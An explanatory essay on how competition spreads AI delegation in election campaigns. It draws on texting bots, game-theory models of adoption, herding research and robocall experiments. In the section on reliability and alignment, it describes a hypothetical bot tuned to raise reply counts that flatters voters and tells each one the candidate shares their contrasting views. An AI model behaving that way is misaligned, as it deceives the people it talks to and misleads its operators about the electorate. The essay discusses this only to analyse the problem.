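# How competitive pressure spreads AI delegation whatever its reliability

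## What does it mean to delegate to AI, and why study election campaigns?

Delegation to AI means letting a system make or carry out a decision without a person judging each case. A bank delegates when its software approves small loans overnight, and a political campaign delegates when a chatbot answers a voter's question without a staff member reading the answer first. Competition may lead people to delegate before they have the evidence of reliability they would ordinarily be expected to gather. If one side adopts a tool, the other may follow for fear of being without it, before either knows whether it works. Election campaigns provide a long record for checking this claim because opposing candidates have adopted one technology after another: television, robocalls (automatically dialled calls that play a recorded or synthetic voice), voter databases and now generative AI, which produces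 text, images, sound or video.

Voter databases are an example of this competitive pressure. In the mid-2000s, Republicans in the United States were adding consumer data to their voter files to identify possible supporters, and IT World Canada reported that both parties thought the Republicans had made better use of information technology in recent elections. Early in 2006 Harold Ickes, a former deputy chief of staff in Bill Clinton's White House, was raising millions of dollars for a private firm that would compile data on Americans and identify the Democratic voters among them. Edsall (2006), in *Democrats' Data Mining Stirs an Intraparty Battle*, described the aim as blunting a clear Republican lead. "We are way behind the march," Ickes said in NBC News' *Democrats battle over voter data*. The Democratic National Committee, which runs the national party, was already spending money on its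 own database, and its officials objected that a second one would divert money and energy.

So the Democrats wanted the tool because their opponents had it. It is harder to say whether they would have wanted it as much if it had worked badly. Ickes also complained that out-of-date voter information is "worse than having no database at all", which suggests that he cared about quality. And the Republicans had won the 2004 presidential election using theirs. From outside, it is hard to tell whether a party is copying its rival out of fear or because the evidence suggests the tool works.

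### Drafting, advising and deciding

Most campaign uses of AI fall well short of delegation. At the lowest level, AI helps with drafting. The consultant Matt Lusty told Deseret News (2026) that many consultants already use it for speech drafts, social media statements and research on opponents. Others told NOTUS that they use it to brainstorm and to summarise policy memos. Somebody reads the result and decides whether to keep it, so a bad draft wastes only a few minutes.

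An adviser goes further by predicting or recommending, and a person chooses. Republican strategists have been using Aaru, a platform that imitates a pool of voters with AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks of several steps with little human direction) and polls them about a candidate, an event or an advertisement. Its users told Axios (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026) that this is much faster and cheaper than ordinary polling. Errors are harder to catch here, because a strategist can spot a clumsy sentence by reading it but can't tell from simulated answers whether real voters would give the same ones. To check, the campaign has to run the ordinary poll it hoped to avoid.

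Delegating to AI means letting it make decisions. The clearest current example is the texting bot. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, the company Convos trains an agent on candidate biographies, platforms, policies and event details supplied by the client. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson said that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI steps in once the recipient engages. Convos' chief executive, Tom Carroll, promises an answer within 30 seconds, which leaves little time for staff to approve each one. Although the campaign picks the source material and the opening question, the software decides what to tell each voter about police reform or taxes. One Republican operative told Axios that agents that persuade voters by phone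 are coming.

The level of delegation depends on what people do with the software's output, so the same software can sit at any of the three levels. If staff send out a draft without reading it, they have delegated the message. If they never overrule a recommendation, they have delegated the decision, even if a person is formally in charge. The algorithm used by Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign formally only gave advice, but Haughton (2025), in *Clicks and Mortar*, a review of research on campaigning, blames an "almost slavish belief in the power of data" for misdirecting the campaign.

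### Reliability and alignment

Reliability is how often a tool does what its user wants it to do. Suppose a campaign's texting bot sends one voter in fifty to the wrong polling place. Nobody involved wants this. The mistakes come from gaps in the bot's information, they affect supporters and opponents alike, and anyone with a list of the correct addresses can count them. Connecting the bot to the official register of polling places would probably fix the problem. Similar errors have occurred outside campaigns. In February 2024, Fortune (2024) covered a report by AI experts and election officials who found that popular chatbots were giving voters false and misleading information. Those models are now several generations old, so the finding illustrates the kind of error but not its current rate.

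Now suppose a second bot never gets an address wrong. Its maker has tuned it to increase the number of replies, because replies are easy to count. Over many thousands of conversations, it has learned to compliment people and agree with them, because they then write back more. It tells a voter who wants lower taxes that the candidate shares the concern, and it tells a neighbour who wants more spending that the candidate shares that concern too. Replies go up, but the campaign wanted votes and a true account of the candidate's positions. The bot is an example of imperfectly aligned AI, meaning a system whose learned aims differ somewhat from what its users or developers intend. "Aim" here means whatever result training has made the system steer towards, and does not imply consciousness or malice.

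The flattering bot is a made-up example, but the temptation to judge a bot by the wrong number is real. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, told NPR that some people talk to its agent "for hours", and meant it as a point in the product's favour. That may be a good sign, but a bot that kept people talking by flattering them would produce the same figure.

Strictly, the second bot is unreliable too, since it often fails to do what the campaign wants. But the two words are worth keeping apart because the second fault is harder to notice. Voters complain about wrong addresses, whereas flattery looks like success, at least until two neighbours compare the messages they received. A more capable model will probably make fewer mistakes about polling places, but it may well flatter better. Campaigns also use what voters tell the bots to shape later messages, so a bot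 that draws out pleasant agreement could mislead the campaign about the electorate.

### Adoption regardless of quality

Buyers adopt a tool regardless of quality when they would be about as likely to adopt it if they knew it worked worse. A campaign that buys a database only because its opponent has one can still, by luck, get an excellent product.

The definition depends on what the buyer would have done if the AI had looked less reliable, which nobody can observe. Evidence has to come from the pattern of adoption, and each pattern also has an explanation that doesn't involve competitive pressure.

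Three patterns would support the claim that competition spreads AI delegation whatever its reliability. First, campaigns might adopt a tool before anyone has evaluated it. This is weaker evidence when a campaign stakes little on the tool, because a small trial is also a way to evaluate it. Second, campaigns might keep using a tool after poor results. This is better evidence, provided they knew about the results and weren't using the tool for another purpose, such as raising money. Third, adoption might follow rivals' adoption more closely than it follows performance. This pattern is the closest to the claim but the hardest to interpret, because a rival's choice carries information about the tool. Haughton describes fads and a "herd-like mentality" in campaigning, but he says campaigns copy approaches that worked elsewhere, which the political scientist Taylor Boas calls "success contagion".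 Campaigns that copy winners are still following performance, if crudely, so stronger evidence would come from campaigns that copy a tool whose users lost or whose measured benefit was zero.

Campaigns that wait for tests, drop a tool when it disappoints, or decline to adopt one after a rival does would be evidence against the claim that competitive pressure spreads AI delegation whatever its reliability. Some evidence of this kind already exists. Woolley and Trauthig (2024), in *Self-Regulation Won’t Prevent Problematic Political Uses of Generative AI*, interviewed campaign professionals before the 2024 election. Those working on federal races were reluctant to let generative AI communicate with voters and were watching state and local campaigns to see what worked. They were waiting for evidence, or at least for others to make mistakes first, although interviewees also mentioned the scrutiny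 that national races attract.

In the same interviews, many people said they felt compelled to use the technology because they feared that competitors would outpace them. This shows that they felt competitive pressure, but not that they would have bought a tool they knew to be worse, because people who fear a rival will outpace them with a tool think it works, or at least that it might. Statements from people with a product to sell deserve more skepticism. Higher Ground Labs, which invests in political technology for progressives, warned in its *Political Tech Landscape Report* that ignoring AI while the opposition adopts it means risking "lagging behind".

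A buyer's reluctance to use AI also doesn't prove that a rival pressured them into it. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia in 2026, described himself as "personally pretty against AI." He had drafted a proposal to block data centers that lacked local consent, yet his campaign texted voters with AI chatbots. He said the bots were another way to make people feel listened to, and did not cite his opponent as a reason.

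### Why campaigns make a good test

An election for a single office is a zero-sum contest, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Firms in a growing market can all benefit from a new technology, and a firm that adopts it late may still make a profit, but a candidate who comes second gets nothing. Game theorists can therefore describe conditions in which both sides buy a tool that leaves neither better off. The fixed election date adds to the pressure, because proof that a tool works can't help a candidate if it arrives after the vote.

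A campaign learns very little about any one tool from the election result. Haughton quotes the political scientist Lynn Vavreck, who attributes this to the "competitive, cumulative, and contemporaneous nature of campaigns", in which both sides act at once on the same voters by many means. In a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, for example, a political committee aligned with the Democrats hired Convos. Deseret News reports that the company messaged more than a million voters and generated more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, or about one for every hundred people texted. The committee's side won by a large margin, but we can't tell from the margin whether the bot helped, because we can't see how the same race would have gone without the texts. Ambiguity here means this difficulty in telling whether a tool helps, and interested parties add to it. Glenn Kefford, whose work on data-driven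 campaigning Haughton reviews, found that some of the published claims come from public relations teams looking for business and others from campaigns exaggerating their abilities to scare opponents.

Elections also recur every two or four years, with the same parties facing the same choice, so an observer can check whether they used a tool again after seeing the results and what their opponents did in the meantime. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, describe AI in politics as an arms race in which any advantage will probably be temporary. An observer would see such an advantage fade over repeated elections.

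Two things complicate the use of campaigns as a test case. First, people in the campaign industry told Tech Policy Press that it may adopt AI more slowly than other sectors because campaigns are short-lived and lack permanent staff to train, so slow adoption does not always reflect caution. Second, much of the research is American, and Haughton warns against taking the United States as a benchmark, given its two-party system and exceptionally high campaign spending.

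Randomized field experiments let researchers measure the effects of campaigning instead of guessing at them. A researcher takes a list of, say, 200,000 registered voters and has a computer pick half of them at random. The campaign calls that half and leaves the other half alone. Because the groups were divided by chance, they should be alike in age, income, enthusiasm and everything else except the calls. After the election, the researcher looks up both groups in the official records, which in the United States show who voted but not for whom. The records might show that 41 per cent of the first group voted and 40 per cent of the second.

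That gap of one percentage point is the intent-to-treat effect, the average difference in turnout between everyone assigned to the calls, reached or not, and everyone assigned to no calls. It includes people who never picked up because those who answer a stranger's call differ from those who don't. They may be older, more often at home, or keener on politics, and might have voted in greater numbers anyway. Comparing only the people reached with the group assigned to no calls would attribute that existing difference to the call. If a quarter of the first group answered, and if an unanswered call does nothing, the effect on those who answered is one point divided by a quarter, or four points. A campaign deciding whether to buy the calls will usually find the one-point figure more useful, since it has to pay to dial the whole list.

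With 100,000 people in each group, chance alone will seldom produce a gap of more than about 0.4 points, so a one-point gap is probably real. With 10,000 in each group, chance can easily produce a one-point gap, and the campaign would have learned almost nothing. Few campaigns want to leave tens of thousands of voters alone to learn something that will mostly benefit others, which is one reason ambiguity persists even where a method exists to reduce it.

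Experimental results also become outdated. Jessica Alter, who chairs Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. If she is right, an early trial would overstate how well texting worked for later campaigns, and texting became less effective partly because so many campaigns adopted it.

The main limit on applying lessons from campaigns to higher-stakes uses of AI is that failures in campaigns are usually less serious. A campaign tool that fails usually wastes some money and loses some goodwill, and there will be another election. A failed decision in another field, such as one about a military strike, may not be reversible.

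## Why would a rival adopt a tool it expects to fail?

A campaign can sensibly buy a tool that will probably fail, but only if the prize is large, the tool is cheap and a failure would not do much damage. The opponent need not have bought the tool first. A game with two campaigns shows the arithmetic, using illustrative numbers that do not describe any real product.

### A game with two campaigns

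Two evenly matched candidates are running for one seat. Winning is worth 100 units to each, so one percentage point of winning chance is worth one unit. A vendor offers both campaigns a texting bot for 0.5 units. If the bot works, it moves 5 points of winning chance from the opponent to the buyer. If it fails, perhaps by irritating people, 1 point moves the other way. The bot works with probability q.

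On average the buyer gains 5q points, loses 1 − q points and pays 0.5 units, which comes to 6q − 1.5 units. That is zero when q is 25 per cent. This figure is the bot's break-even reliability, the lowest chance of working at which adopting it still pays the adopter. For any tool of this kind,

q* = (c/V + loss) / (gain + loss)

where c is the price, V is the value of winning, and the gain and loss are changes in the chance of winning. With the numbers above, q* = (0.005 + 0.01) / (0.05 + 0.01) = 0.25.

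Now suppose both campaigns know that q is 30 per cent. Each expects the bot to fail seven times in ten, but also to add 0.8 of a point on average. The bot's price is 0.5 units, which leaves an expected profit of 0.3. The table gives one campaign's expected payoff for each combination of choices.

| | Rival does not adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Campaign does not adopt** | 50.0 | 49.2 |
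| **Campaign adopts** | 50.3 | 49.5 |

Adopting is better by 0.3 in both columns, so both campaigns adopt. Their expected gains cancel, leaving the odds even and each campaign 0.5 units worse off than if neither had bought the bot. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both would do better under a binding agreement to abstain, but a campaign that abstained alone would fall to 49.2.

Each campaign's profit from adopting is 0.3 whether or not its rival adopts, so the rival's choice does not affect the decision. If both campaigns buy the bot in the same month, they may each have done the same calculation, even if it looks like panic or copying. Reliability changes the decision only when it crosses the break-even point. Both campaigns would buy a bot with a 90 or even a 30 per cent chance of working, but neither would buy one with a 20 per cent chance. Even a perfect bot would leave both campaigns 0.5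 units poorer, though voters might gain from accurate answers.

Break-even reliability falls as the stakes rise. If winning were worth 1,000 units and the bot's price stayed the same, it would be 17.5 per cent. With these gains and losses, it can't fall below one in six, however cheap the bot or valuable the seat. Even so, the caution of the federal campaigns in Woolley and Trauthig's interviews suggests that the most important races don't have the lowest standards, perhaps because heavier scrutiny makes failure more damaging.

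Break-even reliability depends heavily on the size of that loss. If angry voters raise the loss from 1 point to 3, break-even reliability rises to (0.005 + 0.03) / (0.05 + 0.03), or about 44 per cent. A bot that works 30 per cent of the time would then lose its buyer 0.6 of a point on average, before counting its price, and neither campaign would want it.

The formula leaves out harm to third parties. Suppose each failed bot also causes 10 units of harm to the voters it misinforms. Two campaigns using a bot that fails 70 per cent of the time would together cause 14 units of expected harm, yet adopting it would still be worth 0.3 to each. Making the harm ten times worse would not change their decision. It would change only if the harm also affected the campaign, through lost votes, a fine or a higher price.

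The least realistic assumption is that the campaigns know q, the gain and the loss. A manager who knows only that a bot works somewhere between 10 and 50 per cent of the time can't use the formula to decide, and may look at what other campaigns are doing instead.

### How a bandwagon starts and where it stops

A bandwagon is a process in which each adoption raises the pressure on the remaining rivals to adopt. The management scholars Rosenkopf and Abrahamson (1999), in *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, extended a model of this process that they had first published in 1993. In the basic version, an organisation adopts when

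B = I + A·n > 0

Each organisation starts with its own assessment, I, of the profit it would make by adopting, which is negative if it expects a loss. The bandwagon pressure, in the same units as the profit, is A·n, where A is the level of ambiguity and n is the number of organisations that have already adopted. As n grows, the organisation's own assessment counts for less.

In a group of 20 campaigns whose assessments average −1, with a standard deviation of 0.75, about 18 expect to lose by adopting and about two expect to gain. The two that expect to gain adopt first, which creates a pressure of 0.4 if ambiguity is 0.2. That is enough to make about two more campaigns adopt, the ones that expected to lose less than 0.4.

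| Adopters so far | Pressure (A = 0.2) | Adopters after the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | about 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | about 8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | about 16 |
| 16 | 3.2 | about 20 |

A campaign that expected to lose 1.2 units would not adopt the tool when only four others had, because −1.2 + 0.8 is still below zero, but it would adopt once eight had. No one in this example learns anything good about the tool between the first round and the last.

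With ambiguity at 0.05, the same two optimists create a pressure of only 0.1. Hardly any campaign is that close to indifferent, so the bandwagon stops at about two. At an ambiguity of 0.10, it stops at about five campaigns, but at 0.11 it reaches about 18. These figures are averages. About one in seven groups of 20 would have no optimist to go first, so no bandwagon would start.

A bandwagon therefore needs some disagreement. In Rosenkopf and Abrahamson's simulations with ambiguity at 0.2, no organisation adopted when the standard deviation of the assessments was below about 0.4, because almost all of them expected a loss. Small increases above that level produced many adoptions. Above about 1.0 the bandwagons shrank again, because the gap between the last adopter's assessment and that of the next most reluctant organisation was often too large for a single extra adoption to overcome.

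### What happens when the losses become known

If the first two campaigns lose money, the other 18 should hear about it. The 1999 extension accounts for this by adding the average profit of earlier adopters, which becomes public after a delay and has a weight of 1 − A. Higher ambiguity therefore makes campaigns respond more to how many others have adopted and less to those adopters' profits.

In the example with ambiguity at 0.2, suppose the early adopters lose 1 unit on average. News of this lowers every other campaign's assessment by 0.8. If the news arrives when two campaigns have adopted, the pressure of 0.4 is too small to offset it, and the bandwagon stops. If it arrives when eight have adopted, the pressure is 1.6 and the net push is 0.8. Most of the campaigns that a push of 0.8 can move have already adopted, so the bandwagon stops at about eight. If it arrives when 16 have adopted,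 the net push is 2.4, and nearly all the others join despite knowing that the tool has lost money.

Rosenkopf and Abrahamson found this pattern across thousands of simulated cases. Longer delays in bad news produced larger bandwagons, but mainly at moderate ambiguity. When ambiguity was below about 0.10, few organisations adopted, whatever the delay. When it was above about 0.60, the influence of other adopters outweighed the bad news, however early it came.

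The model also gives some adopters more influence than others. Bandwagons spread further when organisations with high reputations adopted first. These bandwagons spread widely at an ambiguity of 0.40 or more, however unequal the reputations were, while those started by organisations with low reputations needed about 0.60. This matters for the federal campaigns that were watching state and local ones for results. If the model is right, a tool that starts in city council races will meet more resistance than one a presidential campaign has already used.

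Rosenkopf and Abrahamson assume that bandwagon pressure exists and simulate how far it would go, so their results are not evidence for it. Because A·n has no upper limit, a large enough crowd must eventually outweigh any opinion. Nobody has a ready way to measure a campaign's ambiguity as 0.2 rather than 0.05. The model also leaves out abandonment, so an organisation that drops the tool a month after adopting it still counts as an adopter, which inflates the crowd. In the model, the group's membership is fixed, every member sees every adoption, and ambiguity stays constant however much experience accumulates. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson list most of these limits themselves.

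Another reason campaigns fit the model imperfectly is that 20 congressional campaigns in 20 districts don't compete with one another. Each has only one or two serious rivals. The campaigns share consultants, donors and party committees, so pressure to adopt what others in the profession use can spread among them, but each fears losing to a better-equipped opponent only in its own race.

### Fear, inference and reputation

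The term A·n covers several motives, which respond differently to evidence that a tool is bad.

One reason is the fear of falling below average. As more rivals adopt the tool, a campaign without it runs a growing risk of being far behind if the tool works, so adopting it is a kind of insurance. This gives a campaign an extra reason to adopt when falling behind hurts more than getting equally far ahead helps, as it does for a digital director who would be fired for being the only one without a chatbot. A campaign that cares only about its chance of winning has no such extra reason, as in the two-campaign game, where the gain from adopting was 0.3 whatever the rival did. The fear depends on the tool having some chance of working, so clear proof that the tool is useless should end the fear.

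The fear of looking abnormal could persist despite such proof. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson describe how, once an innovation becomes normal, organisations without it begin to look illegitimate to the people they depend on. A campaign might buy a chatbot because donors ask about its AI strategy, and the purchase would satisfy them even if the chatbot never persuaded a voter. Such a campaign would probably talk about the tool often but seldom use it.

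*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents played the part of firms. One agent, playing a cautious, medium-sized financial firm, saw very high adoption in its market and reasoned that "we're falling behind competitors if we wait longer". Competition drove its decision to adopt, but it chose the more expensive of the available suppliers because safety and accuracy mattered more to it than savings. The paper interprets the case as social pressure consistent with people inferring information from one another, though the agent's stated reason is closer to fear of falling behind. Because the firm was simulated, the case illustrates a line of reasoning and is not evidence about how real firms decide.

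People may also follow a crowd because they think it knows something. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), the economist Abhijit Banerjee describes 100 diners choosing one after another between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51 per cent chance that A is better. Each diner also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the one diner whose hint favours A happens to choose first.

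The first diner goes to A, so the second can infer that the first had a hint for A. The second diner's own hint is for B. The two hints cancel, so she also goes to A because of its slight initial advantage. She would have gone there whatever her hint had been, so her choice gives the third diner no new information. The third is therefore in the same position as the second and does the same, as does everyone after her. All 100 diners end up at A, although anyone who could pool their hints would be practically certain that B was better.

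Each diner wants the better restaurant and uses the evidence sensibly, yet together they choose the worse one. A herd of campaigns could form in the same way around a voter database or a texting bot, and from outside it would look much like fear. Unlike fear, a herd should be easy to break. If the second diner had followed her own hint, the third would have known of it and chosen B, as would everybody after her. One public, credible test of a campaign tool might have the same effect on a herd of campaigns. Banerjee also shows that a large enough group may do better if its first few members have to decide without seeing anyone else's choice, because their choices then reflect their own information.

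Managers may also follow rivals to protect their careers. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) analysed managers who copy others' investments and ignore what they know because they worry about how the labour market will judge them. If able managers tend to make the same mistakes, a manager who disagrees with a colleague looks less able, while two who are wrong together may both have been good judges with bad luck. In a review of such models, Devenow and Welch (1996) describe managers who "hide in the herd" so that nobody can evaluate them.

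Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that shared mistakes are not necessary for herding, except in special cases. A numerical example in the spirit of their model shows why. A new campaign tool has a 60 per cent chance of success. A campaign that adopts it gains 1 unit if it succeeds and loses 2 if it fails. Each manager has a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time. The first manager's hint is favourable, which raises the chance of success to about 78 per cent, so she adopts. The second manager sees her adopt, but his own hint is unfavourable. The two hints cancel, so he puts the chance of success at 60 per cent again.

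Adopting the manager's candidate tool now has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2, or −0.2 units, so he expects it to lose money. But observers will judge him by whether his choice matched what happened, and the tool is still more likely to succeed than fail. He therefore adopts it to look like a good judge.

A public test helps less against this motive, because the second manager already knows that adoption is a bad bet. He would change his mind if the candidate judged him by the money he lost, or if the evidence were strong enough to make success less likely than failure. Banerjee points out that this kind of problem arises only where someone decides on another person's behalf, which is normal in a large campaign.

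### The race to be first

The models so far explain why a campaign follows. Other models, developed for firms, address who goes first and how soon. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied two firms that can each adopt a technology at any time. As Hoppe (2002) explains in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, adoption gets cheaper over time, but the first firm to adopt takes business from the other until the other follows. There is thus an ideal date for going first. If one firm plans to wait for that date, its rival does better by adopting slightly earlier. The first firm then does better by going earlier still, and so on until the leader adopts so early, and at such cost, that leading is worth no more than following.

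Both firms in this model know exactly what the technology is worth. The model explains why rivals adopt a good tool too soon, when it is still expensive, but not why they would buy a bad one. Fudenberg and Tirole found that the firms don't always rush. If being first brings only a small gain, they can settle on adopting late together, which is better for both.

Doubt about a tool can stop firms from racing to adopt it. In Hoppe's model, a new technology may turn out to be worthless, and both firms learn whether it works as soon as one adopts it. They race when success is likely, but when it is unlikely enough, each would rather wait for the other to try it. A small fall in the chance of success can therefore switch the firms from racing to waiting and leave both better off, because they no longer waste money trying to be first. In this model, poor reliability does hold rivals back, contrary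 to the claim that competition spreads AI delegation whatever its reliability.

The result depends on rivals being able to see how the tool worked for the first adopter. Campaigns can learn little about any one tool from an election result, so they have less to gain from letting an opponent go first.

A rival may also gain by waiting if the tool improves. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late than Early*, modelled two firms developing a product whose quality rises with time. Under some conditions the firms race, but under others one enters early with a crude version while the other waits, brings out a better product and earns more in the long run. In their example, waiting pays when customers differ enough in how much they care about quality, because the two firms can then serve different buyers. This is hard to apply to an election, where a candidate can't win with only the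 minority of voters who prefer the cruder campaign. Hoppe also reports later work in which firms raced whenever quality improved at no cost to them. A campaign likewise bears little of the expense of improving AI models.

The evidence from industry is mixed. Hoppe cites a study of American daily newspapers between 1964 and 1967, which found that a newspaper was less likely to adopt a new type of printing press if its only local competitor had closed. This is consistent with rivals hastening adoption. A study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found that firm size affected adoption, but found little sign that the number or order of adopters did. Across 50 consumer and business markets, almost half of the pioneers failed and later entrants were more successful on average, so many firms made the mistake of entering early.

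Rivals can also be very slow to adopt something that works. Engineers developed the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, in 1949. The first large American producer waited until 1964 to install one, and by 1980 the furnaces accounted for 80 per cent of the country's steel capacity.

### What the sellers earn

In the two-campaign game, each campaign pays a vendor 0.5 units for its bot. The vendor earns the same amount whether the bot works 30 or 90 per cent of the time, unless the contract depends on results or the client returns for another election. On a single sale at a fixed price, the vendor's break-even reliability is therefore zero.

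Campaigns get much of their advice from people with something to sell. In *Agency Problems in Political Campaigns*, Martin and Peskowitz (2017) studied the consulting firms that produce and place television advertisements for US congressional candidates. In the 2010, 2012 and 2014 elections, candidates bought less than 1 per cent of their television advertising directly from stations and cable operators, and nearly all the rest through consultants. Airtime accounted for just over a quarter of all campaign spending, and television took 47 per cent when the consultants' share was included.

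Martin and Peskowitz compared candidates' reported payments to 297 firms with the estimated cost of airing the candidates' advertisements. On average, a candidate paid between $1.41 and $1.44 for each dollar of airtime. Political action committees, which raise and spend money outside the candidates' campaign committees, paid between $2.51 and $2.69. The amount above the cost of airtime covers staff, production and profit, so it is not all waste.

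The way consultants charge matters as much as the amount. In an earlier survey that Martin and Peskowitz cite, about 54 per cent of consultants said they often took a percentage of the client's spending, and 44 per cent often charged a flat fee. Bonuses for winning were also common, at 35 per cent, but only 6 per cent often worked for fees that depended on victory. If a consultant keeps a tenth of whatever a client spends on television, moving $100,000 from television to door-to-door canvassing would cost the consultant $10,000, even if canvassing won more votes. This can affect even an honest consultant's advice. A candidate who has run once or twice can't easily tell how much of that advice reflects the experience of dozens of campaigns and how much reflects the consultant's financial interest.

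This arrangement predates the data. In *Campaign Consultants*, the Center for Public Integrity counted more than $1.78 billion in payments to consultants in 2003 and 2004, including nearly $1.2 billion to those who handled advertising. Most of that money bought airtime, and the totals include commissions without listing them separately.

This does not prove that consultants sold campaigns a tool that did not work. Martin and Peskowitz measured prices rather than votes. They cite research in which congressional candidates who hired consultants won larger shares of the vote, although stronger candidates may also find it easier to hire them. They also argue that political conviction partly restrains consultants' self-interest, since consultants tend to work for candidates whose views they share.

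Their results also include a point in favour of competition. Markups were highest in safe seats and lowest in the closest races, where they were generally indistinguishable from zero. Candidates in close races apparently watched their suppliers more carefully. If pressure simply made candidates careless, we would expect markups to be highest in those races. The same candidate also paid a markup about 38 per cent lower after a first campaign. But candidates can compare prices, whereas it is much harder to check whether the advertisements changed any votes, and a close race does not make that easier.

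Competition among sellers may also matter. Republicans paid about 30 cents more per dollar of advertising than Democrats, which Martin and Peskowitz link to the relative scarcity of conservative consultants. In *Parties and Electoral Performance in the Market for Political Consultants*, they found that the best consultants did not generally work on the most competitive campaigns, where their help would have been worth most.

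### When quality decides

A tool's quality determines whether a buyer adopts it when failure would do the buyer enough harm. In the two-campaign game, a bot that gains 5 points when it works and loses 5 when it fails would need to work 55 per cent of the time to be worth adopting. Most campaign software has carried less risk than this, since a text that nobody reads costs a few cents. A bot that speaks freely to voters in the candidate's name can do more damage, so the 44 per cent case, or a worse one, may be a better comparison for it.

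It also helps if results are clear and arrive early. In the bandwagon model, a poor tool barely spreads when ambiguity is 0.05, but at 0.2 its spread depends heavily on whether bad news comes after two adoptions or 16. Turnout experiments reduce the ambiguity only after the election, when a whole season's campaigns may already have adopted the tool. Early results are also more informative if the first users decided independently. A sixth campaign learns more from five that each tried a bot because of their own tests than from five that copied a famous campaign.

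Low adoption alone does not show that buyers are being careful. *The partial adoption trap* (2026), a theoretical model of AI in health care, describes systems that would bring large benefits if enough of an organisation changed its work around them, but little if only some of it did. Each part waits for the others, so the organisation formally adopts the tool but gets little from it. The model's predictions still need testing against data. In principle, though, dependence on others can hold back a good tool as well as spread a bad one, so how widely a tool is used may not reflect its quality.

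The person choosing the tool also has to gain from its success. A manager whose next job depends on having made the usual choices, or a consultant paid by volume, may recommend a tool they know is poor. More evidence would help the candidate overrule them, provided the candidate sees it and can judge it.

Finally, a rival can hold back only if it has time to wait. The firms in Hoppe's model put off adopting a doubtful technology because they expect to still be in business when they find out whether it works. A candidate in the last month of a close race can't expect to still be running by then, but a national party committee will compete again in two years, so it can let the other side try the tool first.

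## Did robocalls spread because they worked?

Robocalls became routine in American campaigns before anyone had good evidence that they worked, and most later experiments found little or no effect on turnout. They are the closest historical parallel to campaigns' use of AI, because a machine took over a job that volunteers and paid callers used to do. But campaigns approved every word of their recordings, so they delegated only the dialling and talking and kept all the judgement to themselves.

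### How widely campaigns used them

*Robo-calls in the 2006 campaign* (Rainie, 2006) reports a Pew survey in which 64 per cent of registered voters had received a recorded political call in the last two months of the campaign, and 24 per cent had received a live one. Only direct mail reached more people than recorded calls. Pew had not asked about phone calls before, so the survey doesn't show how quickly robocalls had spread.

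Campaigns used robocalls most where they had the most to win. Roll Call's *Campaign “Robo-Calls” Pervasive In Iowa And New Hampshire* (2007) reported that by late 2007 recorded calls had reached 81 per cent of likely caucus-goers in Iowa and 68 per cent of likely primary voters in New Hampshire. Roll Call's *Campaign Produces Big Jump In Robo-Calls* (2008) reported that in March 2008, 44 per cent of voters in states that had already held a primary or caucus said they had received such calls, compared with 16 per cent elsewhere.

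The calls were very cheap, at between one and five cents each, according to a report for the US Congress, *Automated Political Telephone Calls ("Robo Calls") in Federal Campaigns* (Garrett, 2008). The report also cited an estimate that the two parties' congressional campaign committees spent just over $600,000 on robocalls in nearly 50 districts in the final week of the 2006 campaign, or about $12,000 a district. Campaigns often bought the calls in the last few days, when a late donation could no longer pay for much else.

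Buyers at the time had little evidence about whether robocalls worked. Garrett quotes the political scientists Donald Green and Alan Gerber, who measure turnout with field experiments. They thought that even a tiny effect might justify such a cheap tool, but wrote that "experimenters have yet to isolate this tiny positive effect".

### What the experiments found

An experiment in Texas tested robocalls under favorable conditions. In March 2006 Don Willett, a justice of the Texas Supreme Court, faced a challenger in the Republican primary. Governor Rick Perry, who was very popular with Republican voters, recorded a message endorsing Willett. Willett's campaign let Green, Gerber and two colleagues, Daron Shaw and James Gimpel, choose at random which of 463,529 Republican voters would receive it.

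J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?*, a summary from a research centre that promotes randomized trials, describes two designs. In one, the researchers picked half of 1,597 precincts and had the campaign call all the target households there. Because precinct totals are public, they could measure whether the call won Willett any votes. In the other, they picked half of 170,927 households in the remaining precincts to call and compared turnout between the two halves.

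The campaign called around midday on the day before the primary, hoping to reach answering machines. It reached 85 per cent of its targets, 54 per cent through an answering machine and 31 per cent when someone picked up. Willett won, but the calls, which cost about five cents each, did not significantly raise turnout or his margin.

*Supplemental Materials for A Meta-Analysis of Voter Mobilization Tactics by Electoral Salience* (Mann and Haenschen, 2024) lists seven American robocall experiments, including this one.

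| Experiment | Effect on turnout (points) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 2001 | −0.6 | −2.4 to 1.2 |
| Latino voters, 2002 | 0.0 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Missouri and North Carolina, 2004 | 0.0 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| Texas primary, 2006 | 0.4 | −0.2 to 1.0 |
| Michigan, 2008 | 1.9 | 0.9 to 2.9 |
| Texas primary, 2014 | 0.6 | 0.0 to 1.2 |
| Six states, 2014 | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

Only the Michigan interval lies clearly above zero, and the message there was unusual. Before the 2008 primary, the recording reminded people that they had voted in the last two general elections but not in the last primary, and that voting records are public. Few candidates would want to pressure voters that way in their own name. When the researchers tried again before the November election, they found only a weakly positive effect.

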